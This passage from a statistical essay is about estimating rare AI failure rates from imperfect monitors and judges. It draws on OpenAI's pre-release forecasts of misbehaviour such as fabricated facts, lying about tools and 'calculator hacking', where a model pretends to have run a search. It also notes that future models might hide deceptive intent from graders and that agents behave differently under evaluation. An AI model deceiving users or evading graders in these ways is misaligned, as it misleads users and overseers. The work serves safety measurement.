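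Wang and colleagues also extend Evans and Moshonov's test to the whole class. They measure the disagreement among the posteriors by the ratio of the upper area to the lower area after the update. In this example it is

1.5 × 2^K/(K + 1)

The ratio starts at 2 before launch, falls to 1.5 after one detection and rises to 13.7 after six. The test then computes an upper limit on the probability of a ratio at least that large, using a class that contains all the prior predictive distributions. After six detections the limit is 15%, which is no sign of conflict, although gamma(2, 2) alone gave 0.7%. The class fails at the 5% level only after nine detections, compared with four for gamma(2, 2).

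The test is this lenient because it reports a conflict only when the data conflict with every prior in the class. Wang and colleagues warn that a wide class will rarely fail the test. In one of their examples, the five counts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 5, although a Poisson model requires the two to be equal. A test for conflict between the mean and the variance gave 0.79 for the whole class, and so found no conflict, but the same kind of test gave 0.003 and 0.039 for the two bounding priors separately. The range of conclusions is more useful to the developer than the test.

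### Are worst-case answers too loose to act on?

Conservative Bayesian inference can give zero confidence in software that has worked millions of times and failed once. This result means that the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to rule out the worst case, and the remedy is to find evidence for stronger beliefs. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad call it misguided to object that the method is absurdly strict. As the assessor describes the prior in finer intervals, the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

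With only a few intervals, though, the difference can be large. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many times software must work without failing before there is a 99% chance that it will handle its next 46 tasks. A uniform prior requires 4,602 successes. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three intervals, the number rises to 46,861.

A related complaint is that nobody believes the worst prior. After six detections, it puts 10% probability on a rate of exactly 6, a number the developer could not have known before launch. In 2026 Salako and Muhammad replied that assessors need not hold such a prior. It matters because they could have held it, given what they said, and their doubts would then have been justified. This reply is fair if the assessor has no other beliefs. But most developers would think rates of 5 and 7 about as plausible as 6, and a density ratio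 class lets them express that.

Zhao and colleagues make a more practical defence. Their figure of 69 million miles shows that a guarantee need not be pessimistic, and a developer can see from a disappointing answer which evidence is missing. For example, a developer whose confidence falls to zero after one detection learns that they need to establish a floor next.

Using sets of priors also complicates decisions. With a single prior, a developer can plan a response to each possible count before launch or choose after seeing the count, and the best choices are the same. Augustin shows in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* that this equivalence fails for sets of priors, so updating every prior and then preparing for the worst can lead to a poorer decision than planning ahead. A developer should therefore decide before launch how to respond to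 each count, taking into account the consequences of being wrong.

The guarantee also depends on the claims it starts from. A company with a clean driving record needs 69 million miles if it claims 90% confidence at the start, but 476 million if it claims 10%. If our developer had claimed 99% confidence in a rate of at most 1, the favourable calculation would have left 24% confidence in that claim after six detections, instead of 3%. The method protects against unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior, but not against an inflated θ or a wrong detection rate.

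## How the verdict depends on the assumed detection rate

All four views assumed that the developer's monitors catch 10% of failures. Nobody in the example has measured that rate, yet changing it can matter more than choosing between the views. Six detections suggest about 600 failures if the monitors catch 1% of them, but only ten, the expected number, if they catch 60%.

### How many detections contradict the estimate

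The calculation is the one-sided test from the second view, with a cut-off of 5%. For a gamma prior with a shape of 2, it has a short form. With

p = b/(b + E) and q = 1 − p

the probability of k or more detections is

P(K ≥ k) = q^k × (1 + kp)

Suppose the monitors catch 20% of failures. The effective exposure is then 10 × 0.2 = 2, so p and q are both one half. The probability of six or more detections is 4/64, or 6.3%, and the probability of seven or more is 4.5/128, or 3.5%. It therefore takes at least seven detections to contradict the estimate.

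The table repeats this for other detection rates and adds the thresholds from the third and fourth views. The mixture column gives the count at which the wide prior, gamma(1, 0.1), outweighs the developer's prior after starting with a weight of 10%. The last column is for a developer who begins 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 and has ruled out rates below 0.5. It gives the count at which the guaranteed confidence in that target falls below one half. (Conservative Bayesian inference originally covered only testing without failures, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to the positive counts needed here.)

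| Assumed detection rate | Detections expected at a failure rate of 1 | Test at the 5% level | Robust mixture | Conservative bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 14 | 22 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 26 | 41 | 11 |

Evans and Moshonov's original P-value also includes any low counts that are less probable than the observed one. It gives the same thresholds as the one-sided test because, even at full detection, a count of zero is more probable under the estimate than a count of 26.

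The test's threshold rises more slowly than the expected number of detections. It is 20 times the expected number at a detection rate of 1%, four times at 10% and 2.6 times at full detection. When the expected number is very small, chance alone can make the actual count several times larger. Chance matters less as the expected number grows, and most of the remaining margin above it comes from uncertainty about the failure rate itself. With unlimited exposure, the multiple would settle at about 2.4, because the prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about 2.4 times its expected value.

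The three threshold columns differ because each uses a different criterion. The mixture needs the most detections at high detection rates, since the wide prior has to predict the count nine times as well as the original before it outweighs it. At that count, the choice between the two priors hardly matters. At full detection, 41 detections give a posterior mean of 3.6 under gamma(2, 2) alone, close to the data-only estimate of 4.1.

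The conservative bound is the strictest. At full detection, it fails at 11 detections, only one more than the average at a failure rate of exactly 1. The threshold is this low because the developer's statement allows the whole 90% to lie at a rate of 0.5, where 11 detections would be improbable. If the 90% were placed at exactly 1, the most favourable position, the threshold would rise to 18.

### The detection rate at which six detections stop being a contradiction

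Because the developer already has a count, it is more useful to ask which detection rates would make that count contradict the estimate. The verdict changes at the detection rate for which q^k × (1 + kp) equals 5%.

| Detected failures | They contradict the estimate if the detection rate is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 10.4% |
| 6 | 18.4% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 77% |
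| 26 or more | any rate |

Six detections contradict the estimate only if the monitors catch less than about 18% of failures. A developer can defend the estimate by claiming that detection is good, and a critic can attack it by claiming that detection is poor. At a detection rate of 60%, six or more detections would have had a 44% probability before launch, and the posterior mean would be exactly 1. At 1%, that probability falls to about one in 13 million, and even two detections would contradict the estimate.

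The verdict is especially sensitive to the assumed detection rate when the monitors detect four failures. The probability of four or more detections is 4.5% if the monitors catch 10% of failures and 5.7% if they catch 11%, so raising the assumed rate by one percentage point moves the probability above the 5% threshold and reverses the verdict against the estimate. An ordinary audit could not distinguish between those two rates.

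The verdicts from the other methods change at different detection rates. After six detections, the wide prior in the mixture outweighs the developer's prior only if the detection rate is below about 11%. The guaranteed confidence under the conservative bound is less than one half at any rate below about 44%.

Neither side should choose a detection rate after seeing the count. A developer who assumed 10% before launch and claims 60% afterwards has changed the counting model, and that change needs as much evidence as a change of prior. The most direct evidence comes from failures already known to the developer. If reviewers insert 100 known failures into the traffic that the monitors check, and the monitors catch ten, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. Six detections contradict the estimate at every rate in that interval, so a fairly small audit would settle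 the test's verdict. It would not settle the mixture's verdict, which changes at a rate of 11%, inside the interval.

With fewer known failures, the detection rate is too uncertain to settle the dispute. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured the detection rate of an automated quality check on an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers read the full transcripts of one batch of conversations and found nine systematic problems. The automated check had caught two of them, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. If a developer had only that much evidence about its monitors, the threshold in our example could be anywhere from 3 to 15 detections.

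An audit also has to use failures that are as hard to detect as the ones being counted. In the same study, a language model acting as a judge was better at spotting problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than problems that required comparing turns, such as the agent losing track of what the customer had agreed to order. A developer who measures the detection rate by inserting obvious failures will overestimate it for subtle ones and so set the threshold too high.

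### High counts are stronger evidence than low ones

With 26 confirmed detections, the count conflicts with the developer's prior whatever detection rate is assumed. Under that prior, even perfect monitors would have had less than a 5% chance of finding that many failures, and weaker monitors would have had a smaller chance. The developer could still question the exposure or the independence of the failures.

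A low count offers no such certainty. Each confirmed detection proves that a failure occurred, but the count puts no limit on how many failures the monitors missed. Suppose the monitors find nothing. If they catch every failure, this result is about 485 million times as probable at a failure rate of 1 as at a rate of 3. If they catch 10%, it is seven times as probable. If they catch 1%, it is only 1.2 times as probable, so the developer has learned almost nothing about which rate is right.

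The second view's test had only a 35% chance of catching a threefold underestimate at a detection rate of 10%, compared with 79% at full detection and 4% at a rate of 1%. When monitoring is poor, the test is therefore likely to miss an optimistic estimate, even though the threshold falls to two detections, because the developer will rarely see that many.

Zero detections can show that an estimate was too high, but only if the monitors catch most failures. Under gamma(2, 2), the probability of zero detections drops below 5% when the detection rate exceeds about 69%.

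Zhang and colleagues describe a batch of 100 conversations in which the automated check that could block a release reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the system's judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but these notes could not trigger the check, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The detection rate in the counting model therefore has to cover every step from a failure to a recorded count, including whether anyone acts on a monitor's output.

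Dividing the count by the detection rate can't correct a count of zero either, because the result is zero whether the rate is 22% or 1%.

### If the developer is unsure of the detection rate

So far each calculation has used one fixed detection rate. A developer who thinks 10% is about right, but is not sure, can give the rate its own prior. A beta distribution is convenient because it covers the range from 0 to 1. Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 10% and is roughly as informative as an audit in which the monitors caught two of 20 known failures. It puts 95% probability on a detection rate between about 1% and 26%.

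To find the new threshold, the developer averages the tail probability q^k × (1 + kp) over the possible detection rates. This raises the threshold because it makes high counts more probable. Suppose the detection rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The probability of four or more detections is 0.7% at the lower rate and 11.1% at the higher, which average to 5.9%, compared with 4.5% at a fixed rate of 10%. The average is higher because going from 10% to 15% raises the probability more than going from 10% to 5% lowers it.

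| Belief about the detection rate | Detections needed to contradict the estimate | Probability of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 4 | 0.7% |
| Beta(2, 18), mean 10% | 5 | 1.8% |
| Beta(1, 9), mean 10% | 5 | 2.6% |
| Beta(0.5, 4.5), mean 10% | 6 | 3.6% |
| Uniform from 0% to 100% | 17 | 33% |

Moderate uncertainty about the detection rate changes the threshold by one or two detections, and six detections still contradict the estimate in every case with a mean of 10%. The uniform distribution has a much larger effect. Its mean is 50%, so a developer who uses it to express ignorance is claiming that the monitors are probably quite good. As with the vague priors in the second and third views, someone can protect an estimate by claiming to know very little.

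Uncertainty matters here when it is about a detection rate that all the failures share. Some failures may be easier to notice than others. If these differences are independent from one failure to the next and the developer knows that the average detection rate is 10%, the number of detections is still Poisson with the same mean, and the threshold stays at four.

An uncertain detection rate also changes the posterior. With a Beta(2, 18) prior, six detections raise the expected detection rate from 10% to 19%, and the posterior mean of the failure rate is 2.1 instead of 2.7. The unexpectedly high count is now explained partly by more failures and partly by better monitoring. The two priors alone determine how much each explanation contributes, because the count depends only on the product of the two rates. If the developer had used a heavy-tailed prior for the failure rate, the same count would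 have raised the expected failure rate more and the expected detection rate less.

Marketing researchers have long used this combination of a gamma rate and a beta chance of being recorded. *Why Does the NBD Model Work?* recommends a model of this type for household purchase records that miss some purchases. Fader and Hardie (2000), in *A Note on Modelling Underreported Poisson Counts*, derive exact formulas for the main posterior distributions in a model of under-reported counts and apply the model to purchases of port wine.

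Even with exact formulas, uninformative priors on both the event rate and the reporting probability are not enough for useful conclusions, according to a 1998 result by Moreno and Girón cited in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024).

On the fourth view, a developer would state a range for the detection rate instead of a distribution. Salako and Muhammad handle failures of unknown kind by taking the lowest confidence across all the possibilities. The same rule can be applied here, and the lowest detection rate in the range always gives the lowest confidence. The range therefore needs a lower limit above zero, because otherwise a single confirmed failure could mean that any number of others were missed, and the guaranteed confidence would fall to zero.

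### False alarms

So far, every detection has been a confirmed real failure. If some are false alarms, the threshold rises again. Suppose false alarms occur independently of real failures and follow a Poisson distribution with mean B over the whole deployment. To get the probability of a total count of k, the developer multiplies the probabilities of the two counts for every way of dividing k into false alarms and real detections, then adds the products. *Reference analysis of the signal + background model in counting experiments* (2011) derives a formula for this sum, but with the gamma prior on the background events (here, the false alarms) instead of the events of interest.

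At a fixed detection rate of 10%, it takes five detections to contradict the estimate if the developer expects half a false alarm, six if it expects one, and seven if it expects two. Six detections no longer contradict the estimate once B, the expected number of false alarms, reaches about 1.4. Over 100 million conversations, that is about one false alarm per 70 million, a rate so low that automated monitors are unlikely to achieve it without human checks.

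Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain why rare failures are so vulnerable to this. They use a language model to estimate what share of views on Pinterest go to content that breaks its rules. If θ is the true share, r the fraction of violations that the model catches and f the fraction of acceptable content that it wrongly flags, then

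measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

When θ is small, nearly all the content is acceptable, so even a tiny f produces many false alarms. With a true share of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 90%, the measured share is 0.19%, almost double the truth. Missed violations can lower the measured share by at most 10%. The effect of false alarms is much larger for our developer, who expects one real detection in 100 million conversations. A monitor that wrongly flags one conversation in a million would raise 100 false alarms over the same number of conversations.

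Solving the equation for θ gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (measured share − f)/(r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models, estimating r and f from a human-labelled sample. When failures are rare, the correction needs a very accurate f. In the example above, an analyst who put the false-alarm rate at 0.15% instead of 0.1% would get a corrected share of 0.04%, less than half the true value. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor at telling good cases from bad, because r − f is then close to zero and small errors in the numerator produce large errors in the corrected share.

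Dobi and colleagues usually leave their figures uncorrected, applying the formula only once false alarms reach about a tenth of the measured level. Labelling errors raise the measured share when violations are rare, so the researchers treat a sudden rise as suspect until experts have reviewed the flagged items that contributed most to it. An AI developer has good reason to do the same, because the rule that 26 detections contradict the estimate at any detection rate holds only for confirmed failures, and 26 raw flags might all be false alarms.

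### OpenAI's search for new kinds of misbehaviour

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study includes a real calculation that rests on an assumed detection rate. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate, alongside forecasts for known kinds, which the next section examines. They then had to work out the lowest rate their search could rule out.

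They assumed that the search would find every new type that occurred at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 items, a rate of about 1 in 70,000.

1. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any new type above the limit and allowed for up to ten such types, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each.
2. The number of times a type appears in the sample is close to a Poisson count. The chance of fewer than ten appearances is 0.5% when the mean is about 20.
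3. A mean of 20 in 700,000 items is a rate of 0.00286%.

The search surfaced no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. If the assumptions hold, any new type was therefore rarer than about one in 35,000.

The assumption of perfect detection matters at two stages and is more doubtful at one of them. Once reviewers have approved a new type, the plan is to build a grader for it, label the sample and check whether the count reaches ten. Suppose this grader misses half of the occurrences at random. If a type occurs 20 times on average, the grader will count it only ten times on average, and the chance that the count falls short of ten rises from 0.5% to 46%. The type would have to occur 40 times on average to restore the original guarantee, so the detectable rate doubles to 0.0057%.

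The detectable rate is 0.00286% divided by the detection rate. It would be 0.013% if graders caught 22% of occurrences, as in Zhang and colleagues' first batch, and 0.029% if they caught 10%.

Random misses do less harm at the earlier stage, when the search has to detect that a new type exists, if one sighting is enough. If a type occurs 20 times on average and the search misses half the occurrences at random, the chance of no sighting is about one in 22,000. The requirement of ten occurrences leaves a generous margin at this stage.

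The assumed detection rate leaves no margin for a type of behaviour that the search can't recognise. If the auditing model classifies every instance of a deceptive behaviour as innocent, the search will miss it whether it occurs ten times or ten thousand. Each type has a 0.5% chance of being missed, so if the search couldn't recognise one type in 200, that would use up the whole error allowance and leave nothing for misses caused by random variation in the count. In a retrospective test by Williams and colleagues, the search would have found "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They describe this as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

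Even with perfect detection, the limit is 0.00286%, or 286 failures per 10 million conversations, which is far above the rates in our example. A search of this size therefore could not distinguish the developer's estimate of 1 failure per 10 million conversations from a rate of 6 or 100 per 10 million.

### Using the same grader before and after release

For the kinds of misbehaviour they already knew about, Williams and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using the same automated graders before and after release. The graders measured how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved, first in simulated conversations and then in real ones. If a grader detects half of all failures in both settings, both measured rates are half the true ones, so their ratio is correct even if the detection rate is unknown.

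False alarms don't cancel in the ratio. They do cancel in the difference between the two rates, because the same number is added to both. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which compares generated drug molecules with a historical archive, gives the algebra for a classifier with the same error rates in both samples. In the notation above, with θ₁ the rate before release and θ₂ the rate after it,

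measured difference = (r − f) × (θ₂ − θ₁)

The added false alarms don't affect the difference, but missed failures shrink it. The table shows both effects for a true increase from 10 to 60, with all rates per 100,000 conversations.

| Grader | Measured before | Measured after | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 60 | 6 | 50 |
| Catches 50% both times | 5 | 30 | 6 | 25 |
| Catches 50% both times, with 5 false alarms | 10 | 35 | 3.5 | 25 |
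| Catches 50% before release and 10% after | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 1 |

A grader with both kinds of error therefore makes a forecast look better than it was, whichever comparison the developer reports. *Beyond survivorship bias* warns that an increase above a tolerance set in advance can then pass as acceptable. If the developer had set a tolerance of 30 per 100,000, the measured difference of 25 would pass although the true increase was 50.

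The last row is the dangerous one because a sixfold increase in failures almost disappears when the grader gets worse at finding them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that a judge's error rates can be measured once and reused for several models only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. OpenAI's main comparison is fairly strong on this point, since GPT-5.4 produced both the simulated and the real responses. But tools behaved differently in the simulation, and a grader may be worse at recognising a false claim about a search when the search results are unrealistic.

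Comparisons between a new model and its predecessor are less reliable. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deceptive intent, and that future models might reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. If that happened between two releases, the measured rate of deception could fall even as the true rate rose.

If graders miss the same share of failures before and after release, the comparison isn't distorted, but users still experience the failures that were missed. The OpenAI graders labelled only the last reply in each conversation in both periods. If they tend to miss failures that are visible only across several turns, as the ordering agent's judge did, the forecast and the later measurement will both be too low and may still agree perfectly.

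Our developer could apply the same idea by estimating detections instead of failures. The developer would predict one detection per 100 million conversations under a fixed set of monitors, with the same relative uncertainty as before, rather than predict one failure per 10 million conversations and assume a detection rate. Six detections would then have a probability of 0.7% and contradict the estimate, whether the monitors caught 1% of failures or 60%. The failure is too rare for a simulation to supply this prediction, but the counts from earlier models could supply it if the same monitors had produced them and were equally good at catching the new model's failures. The developer would still need the detection rate to estimate how many users had encountered a failure.

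## What OpenAI's forecasts show about the size of errors

Much of the disagreement between the four views is about how wrong a pre-release estimate is likely to be. A gamma(2, 2) prior makes a sixfold error almost impossible, so six detections raise the developer's estimate only to 2.7. The third view's priors allow for such errors and give estimates between 4 and 5. Past forecasts can show which assumption is more realistic. The most useful record is the 20 forecasts that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4.

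### How OpenAI made the forecasts

The researchers took about 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The forecast was the share of these new replies that automated graders flagged. The researchers then ran the same graders on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from the second and third weeks after its release. They also made forecasts in hindsight for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the study covers about 1.3 million conversations in total.

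Eleven of the 20 categories are types of disallowed content, such as harassment or support for extremism. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing search results.

The sample left out users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software built on OpenAI's models, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The errors below therefore describe ordinary text chats and may be a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast the behaviour of agents.

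The researchers publicly registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with. One was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting it raised the P-value of the study's main test from 0.20 to 0.66.

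### How far off the forecasts were

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Actual ÷ forecast | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 56.0 |
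| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 267.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 11.0 |

Across all three models, with 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the median error at a factor of 1.5.

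The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which are common. Forecasts that were all exactly ten times too low would have a correlation of 1.

A harder test is to compare the simulation's forecasts with GPT-5.2's rates, which amount to a forecast that nothing will change. The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate, but the results did not support this (P = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

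Calculator hacking was only part of the reason, since the simulation would still have been slightly behind with that category left out. The registered score gives the most weight to common kinds of misbehaviour, so the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did.

If we score the forecasts by ratios instead, which method does better depends on whether we include calculator hacking. In the other 19 categories, the typical error is a factor of 1.7 for the simulation and 2.1 for reusing the old rates. Including calculator hacking raises the simulation's typical error to 2.4 and leaves the error from reusing the old rates at 2.1. The simulation had predicted that calculator hacking would become about six times rarer than under GPT-5.2, but it became three times more common. Reusing the old rates never produced an error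 much larger than fivefold.

The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Across all three models, it predicted the direction of changes that large correctly 84% of the time. That is useful, although a developer doesn't know before launch which categories will change.

### What the errors imply for a prior

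To build a prior from these errors, each can be expressed as a log error, which is the natural logarithm of the actual rate divided by the forecast. The log error is zero for a perfect forecast, 0.69 when the actual rate is twice the forecast and −0.69 when it is half. In the 19 categories other than calculator hacking, the root mean square log error (the square root of the average squared log error) is 0.56, which corresponds to the factor of 1.7 above. The log error for calculator hacking is 3.03, about 5.5 times as large.

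If log errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.56, an underestimate this large would have a probability of about one in 40 million in any one category. That figure exaggerates how unlikely the error is, because the standard deviation excludes the outlier, calculator hacking. Including it raises the standard deviation to 0.87, and the outlier's log error is 3.5 times that. Even then, a normal distribution would produce an underestimate this large in only about one of every 200 sets of 20 forecasts.

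A double-exponential distribution, like the one Holzhauer and Weber used for drug trials, allows for large errors better. Its scale is again 0.56 when set to match the median error. The probability of an underestimate as large as the one for calculator hacking is then about one in 460 for each category, and the probability of at least one in a set of 20 categories is about 4%. In the third view's terms, the prior for the failure rate then has a power tail with c = 1.8.

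The next table applies these distributions to the running example, with an effective exposure of 1. The lognormal and double-exponential priors both have a median of 1 and the spreads just calculated.

| Detected failures | Posterior mean, gamma(2, 2) | Posterior mean, lognormal | Posterior mean, double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 21 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 19.2 |

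The last two priors imply the same typical error size and differ only in how they treat extreme errors. This difference doesn't affect the estimate after one detection, but after six it raises the estimate from 2.9 to 4.2.

A developer can also use the record to set the weight on the wide prior in the third view's mixture. One forecast in 20 was badly wrong, which suggests a weight of 5%. A developer who starts with a uniform prior for the share of bad forecasts would use 2/22, or 9%. After six detections, the posterior mean is 4.1 with the 5% weight and 4.7 with the 9% weight. Even this small record considerably narrows the choice of weight.

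### The errors are lopsided

Five of the 20 actual rates were more than twice the forecast, while the largest overestimate was by a factor of 1.5. The hindsight forecasts have the same pattern. Of the 27 disallowed-content forecasts that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, six missed by a factor of two or more, and all six were too low.

A gamma(2, 2) prior gives too much probability to low rates and too little to high ones. It gives a 26% probability to a rate below half the estimate, which never happened for GPT-5.4, and only 5% to a rate above 2.4 times the estimate, which happened in four of 20 categories. A developer whose forecasts came from this simulation should raise the prior's centre as well as lengthen its upper tail, because actual rates were on average about 1.3 times the forecasts even without calculator hacking.

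Other pre-release methods may be biased in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its behaviour, and giving it a wrong purpose worsened its behaviour. A developer who took failure rates directly from such tests would tend to overestimate them, so a correction learned from one method shouldn't be applied to another.

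### How much can one outlier show about the tail?

Calculator hacking is a single case, and priors with very different tails fit it. The probability of a hundredfold underestimate is about one in 8,000 under the double-exponential prior and about one in 440,000 under a mixture with 5% of its weight on gamma(1, 0.1). Both priors are compatible with one 21-fold miss in 20 forecasts, and telling them apart would take thousands of forecasts.

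The size of the forecast's error is uncertain. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to only about three cases in 200,000 simulated conversations, so the 95% interval for the simulation's underlying rate runs from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. At the top of that range, the actual rate would be eight times the simulation's rate instead of 21 times. Sampling error may have made the gap look larger than it was, but it can't explain all of it, since a simulation that reproduced the real rate would have found about 70 cases.

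Williams and colleagues also forecast nine of the categories using OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts chosen because they had provoked misbehaviour before. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to those models' real failure rates. Seven of the nine forecasts were within a factor of about two of the real rate, but the forecast for help with non-violent crime was 16 times too low and the one for extremism was at least 30 times too low. This gives some support to the pattern of mostly modest errors and a few very large ones, though the evidence is not fully independent because both methods were tested on the same model and the same outcomes.

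I would therefore treat the study as good evidence against normal or gamma tails and poor evidence for any particular value of c.

### Why simulated counts make a prior too narrow

A prior taken directly from a simulation's count can put nearly all its probability far from the actual rate. In the fabricated facts category, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't, the forecast of 127.2 per 100,000 corresponds to about 254 cases in 200,000 conversations. With 100,000 conversations as the unit, that count suggests a gamma(254, 2) prior, which puts 95% of its probability between 112 and 143, but the actual rate was 322.

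The prior is so narrow because it includes only sampling error, the chance variation from simulating a limited number of conversations. It includes no uncertainty about whether simulated conversations differ from real ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, gives a formula for separating the two sources of error. With k₁ simulated cases and k₂ real ones, the variance of the log error due to sampling alone is roughly

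1/k₁ + 1/k₂

For the 19 categories, this predicts a typical error of a factor of 1.3, compared with the actual 1.7. Sampling explains only about a quarter of the average squared log error (0.08 out of 0.31). About eight of the 20 forecasts would fail a test at the 5% level that allowed only for sampling error, when only one would be expected to fail by chance.

The remaining variance is about 0.23, and a developer can add it to the sampling variance of a new forecast:

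variance of the log rate = 1/k₁ + 0.23

For fabricated facts, this widens the 95% range to 49–330, which just includes the actual rate (although that rate helped to set the width). A gamma prior with shape a has a relative variance of 1/a, so the prior based on the 254 simulated cases should have a shape of about 4, not 254. Simulating more conversations hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would provide only about as much information as four observed failures. By this measure, the running example's gamma(2, 2) is wide enough for ordinary errors, and its main fault is its thin upper tail.

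Plain updating can correct a prior that is too narrow if the deployment data outweigh it. The three simulated cases of calculator hacking, plus the half case that the researchers add to each count, would give a gamma(3.5, 2) prior. Real traffic then produced about 246 cases in 700,000 conversations, which makes the posterior mean 27.8 per 100,000, fairly close to the actual rate of 35.2. OpenAI could grade 3.5 times as many real conversations as it had simulated, but the developer in our example has only half as much effective exposure as the prior represents.

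### What caused the large errors

A forecast can fail because users behave differently after the release or because the simulation is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own users instead of conversations from GPT-5.2's users.

Comparing this simulation with GPT-5.4's real replies isolates the error due to the environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing the two simulations isolates the effect of changed conversations. The two ratios multiply to give the full error:

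actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast)

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounted for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

The researchers suspect that the errors came mainly from using different software from the system that serves real users, a difference they say they have since fixed. Tools are a deeper problem, because a simulated web search can't return exactly what a real one would have. This plausibly affected calculator hacking, which depends on a browser. Recognising a test probably didn't lead the model to behave better. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones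 as tests, compared with nearly all traditional evaluations.

Better tool simulation seems possible. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, a language model simulated the tools. At first, a judge shown a simulated session and the real one mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

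If an engineering fault caused the outlier and OpenAI has repaired it, future errors may have thinner tails. But nobody had identified the fault's effect on calculator hacking before the outcome was known, and the next simulation may have a different fault. A developer should therefore keep the prior's heavy tail until several more sets of forecasts have come in without a similar miss.

### Does one bad miss discredit the other forecasts?

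OpenAI concedes that even occasional large errors make the method less trustworthy for launch decisions. When the simulation predicts a big increase in some misbehaviour, the increase may be real or an artefact of the simulation.

All 20 forecasts came from the same simulation, so a fault that distorted one might have distorted the others. Suppose the log errors had equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5 between any two categories. After learning that the log error for calculator hacking was 3.03, a developer should expect the other log errors to average about 1.5, which corresponds to actual rates 4.5 times the forecasts. The actual rates in those categories were about 1.3 times the forecasts, which suggests that little of the calculator hacking error was shared by all categories.

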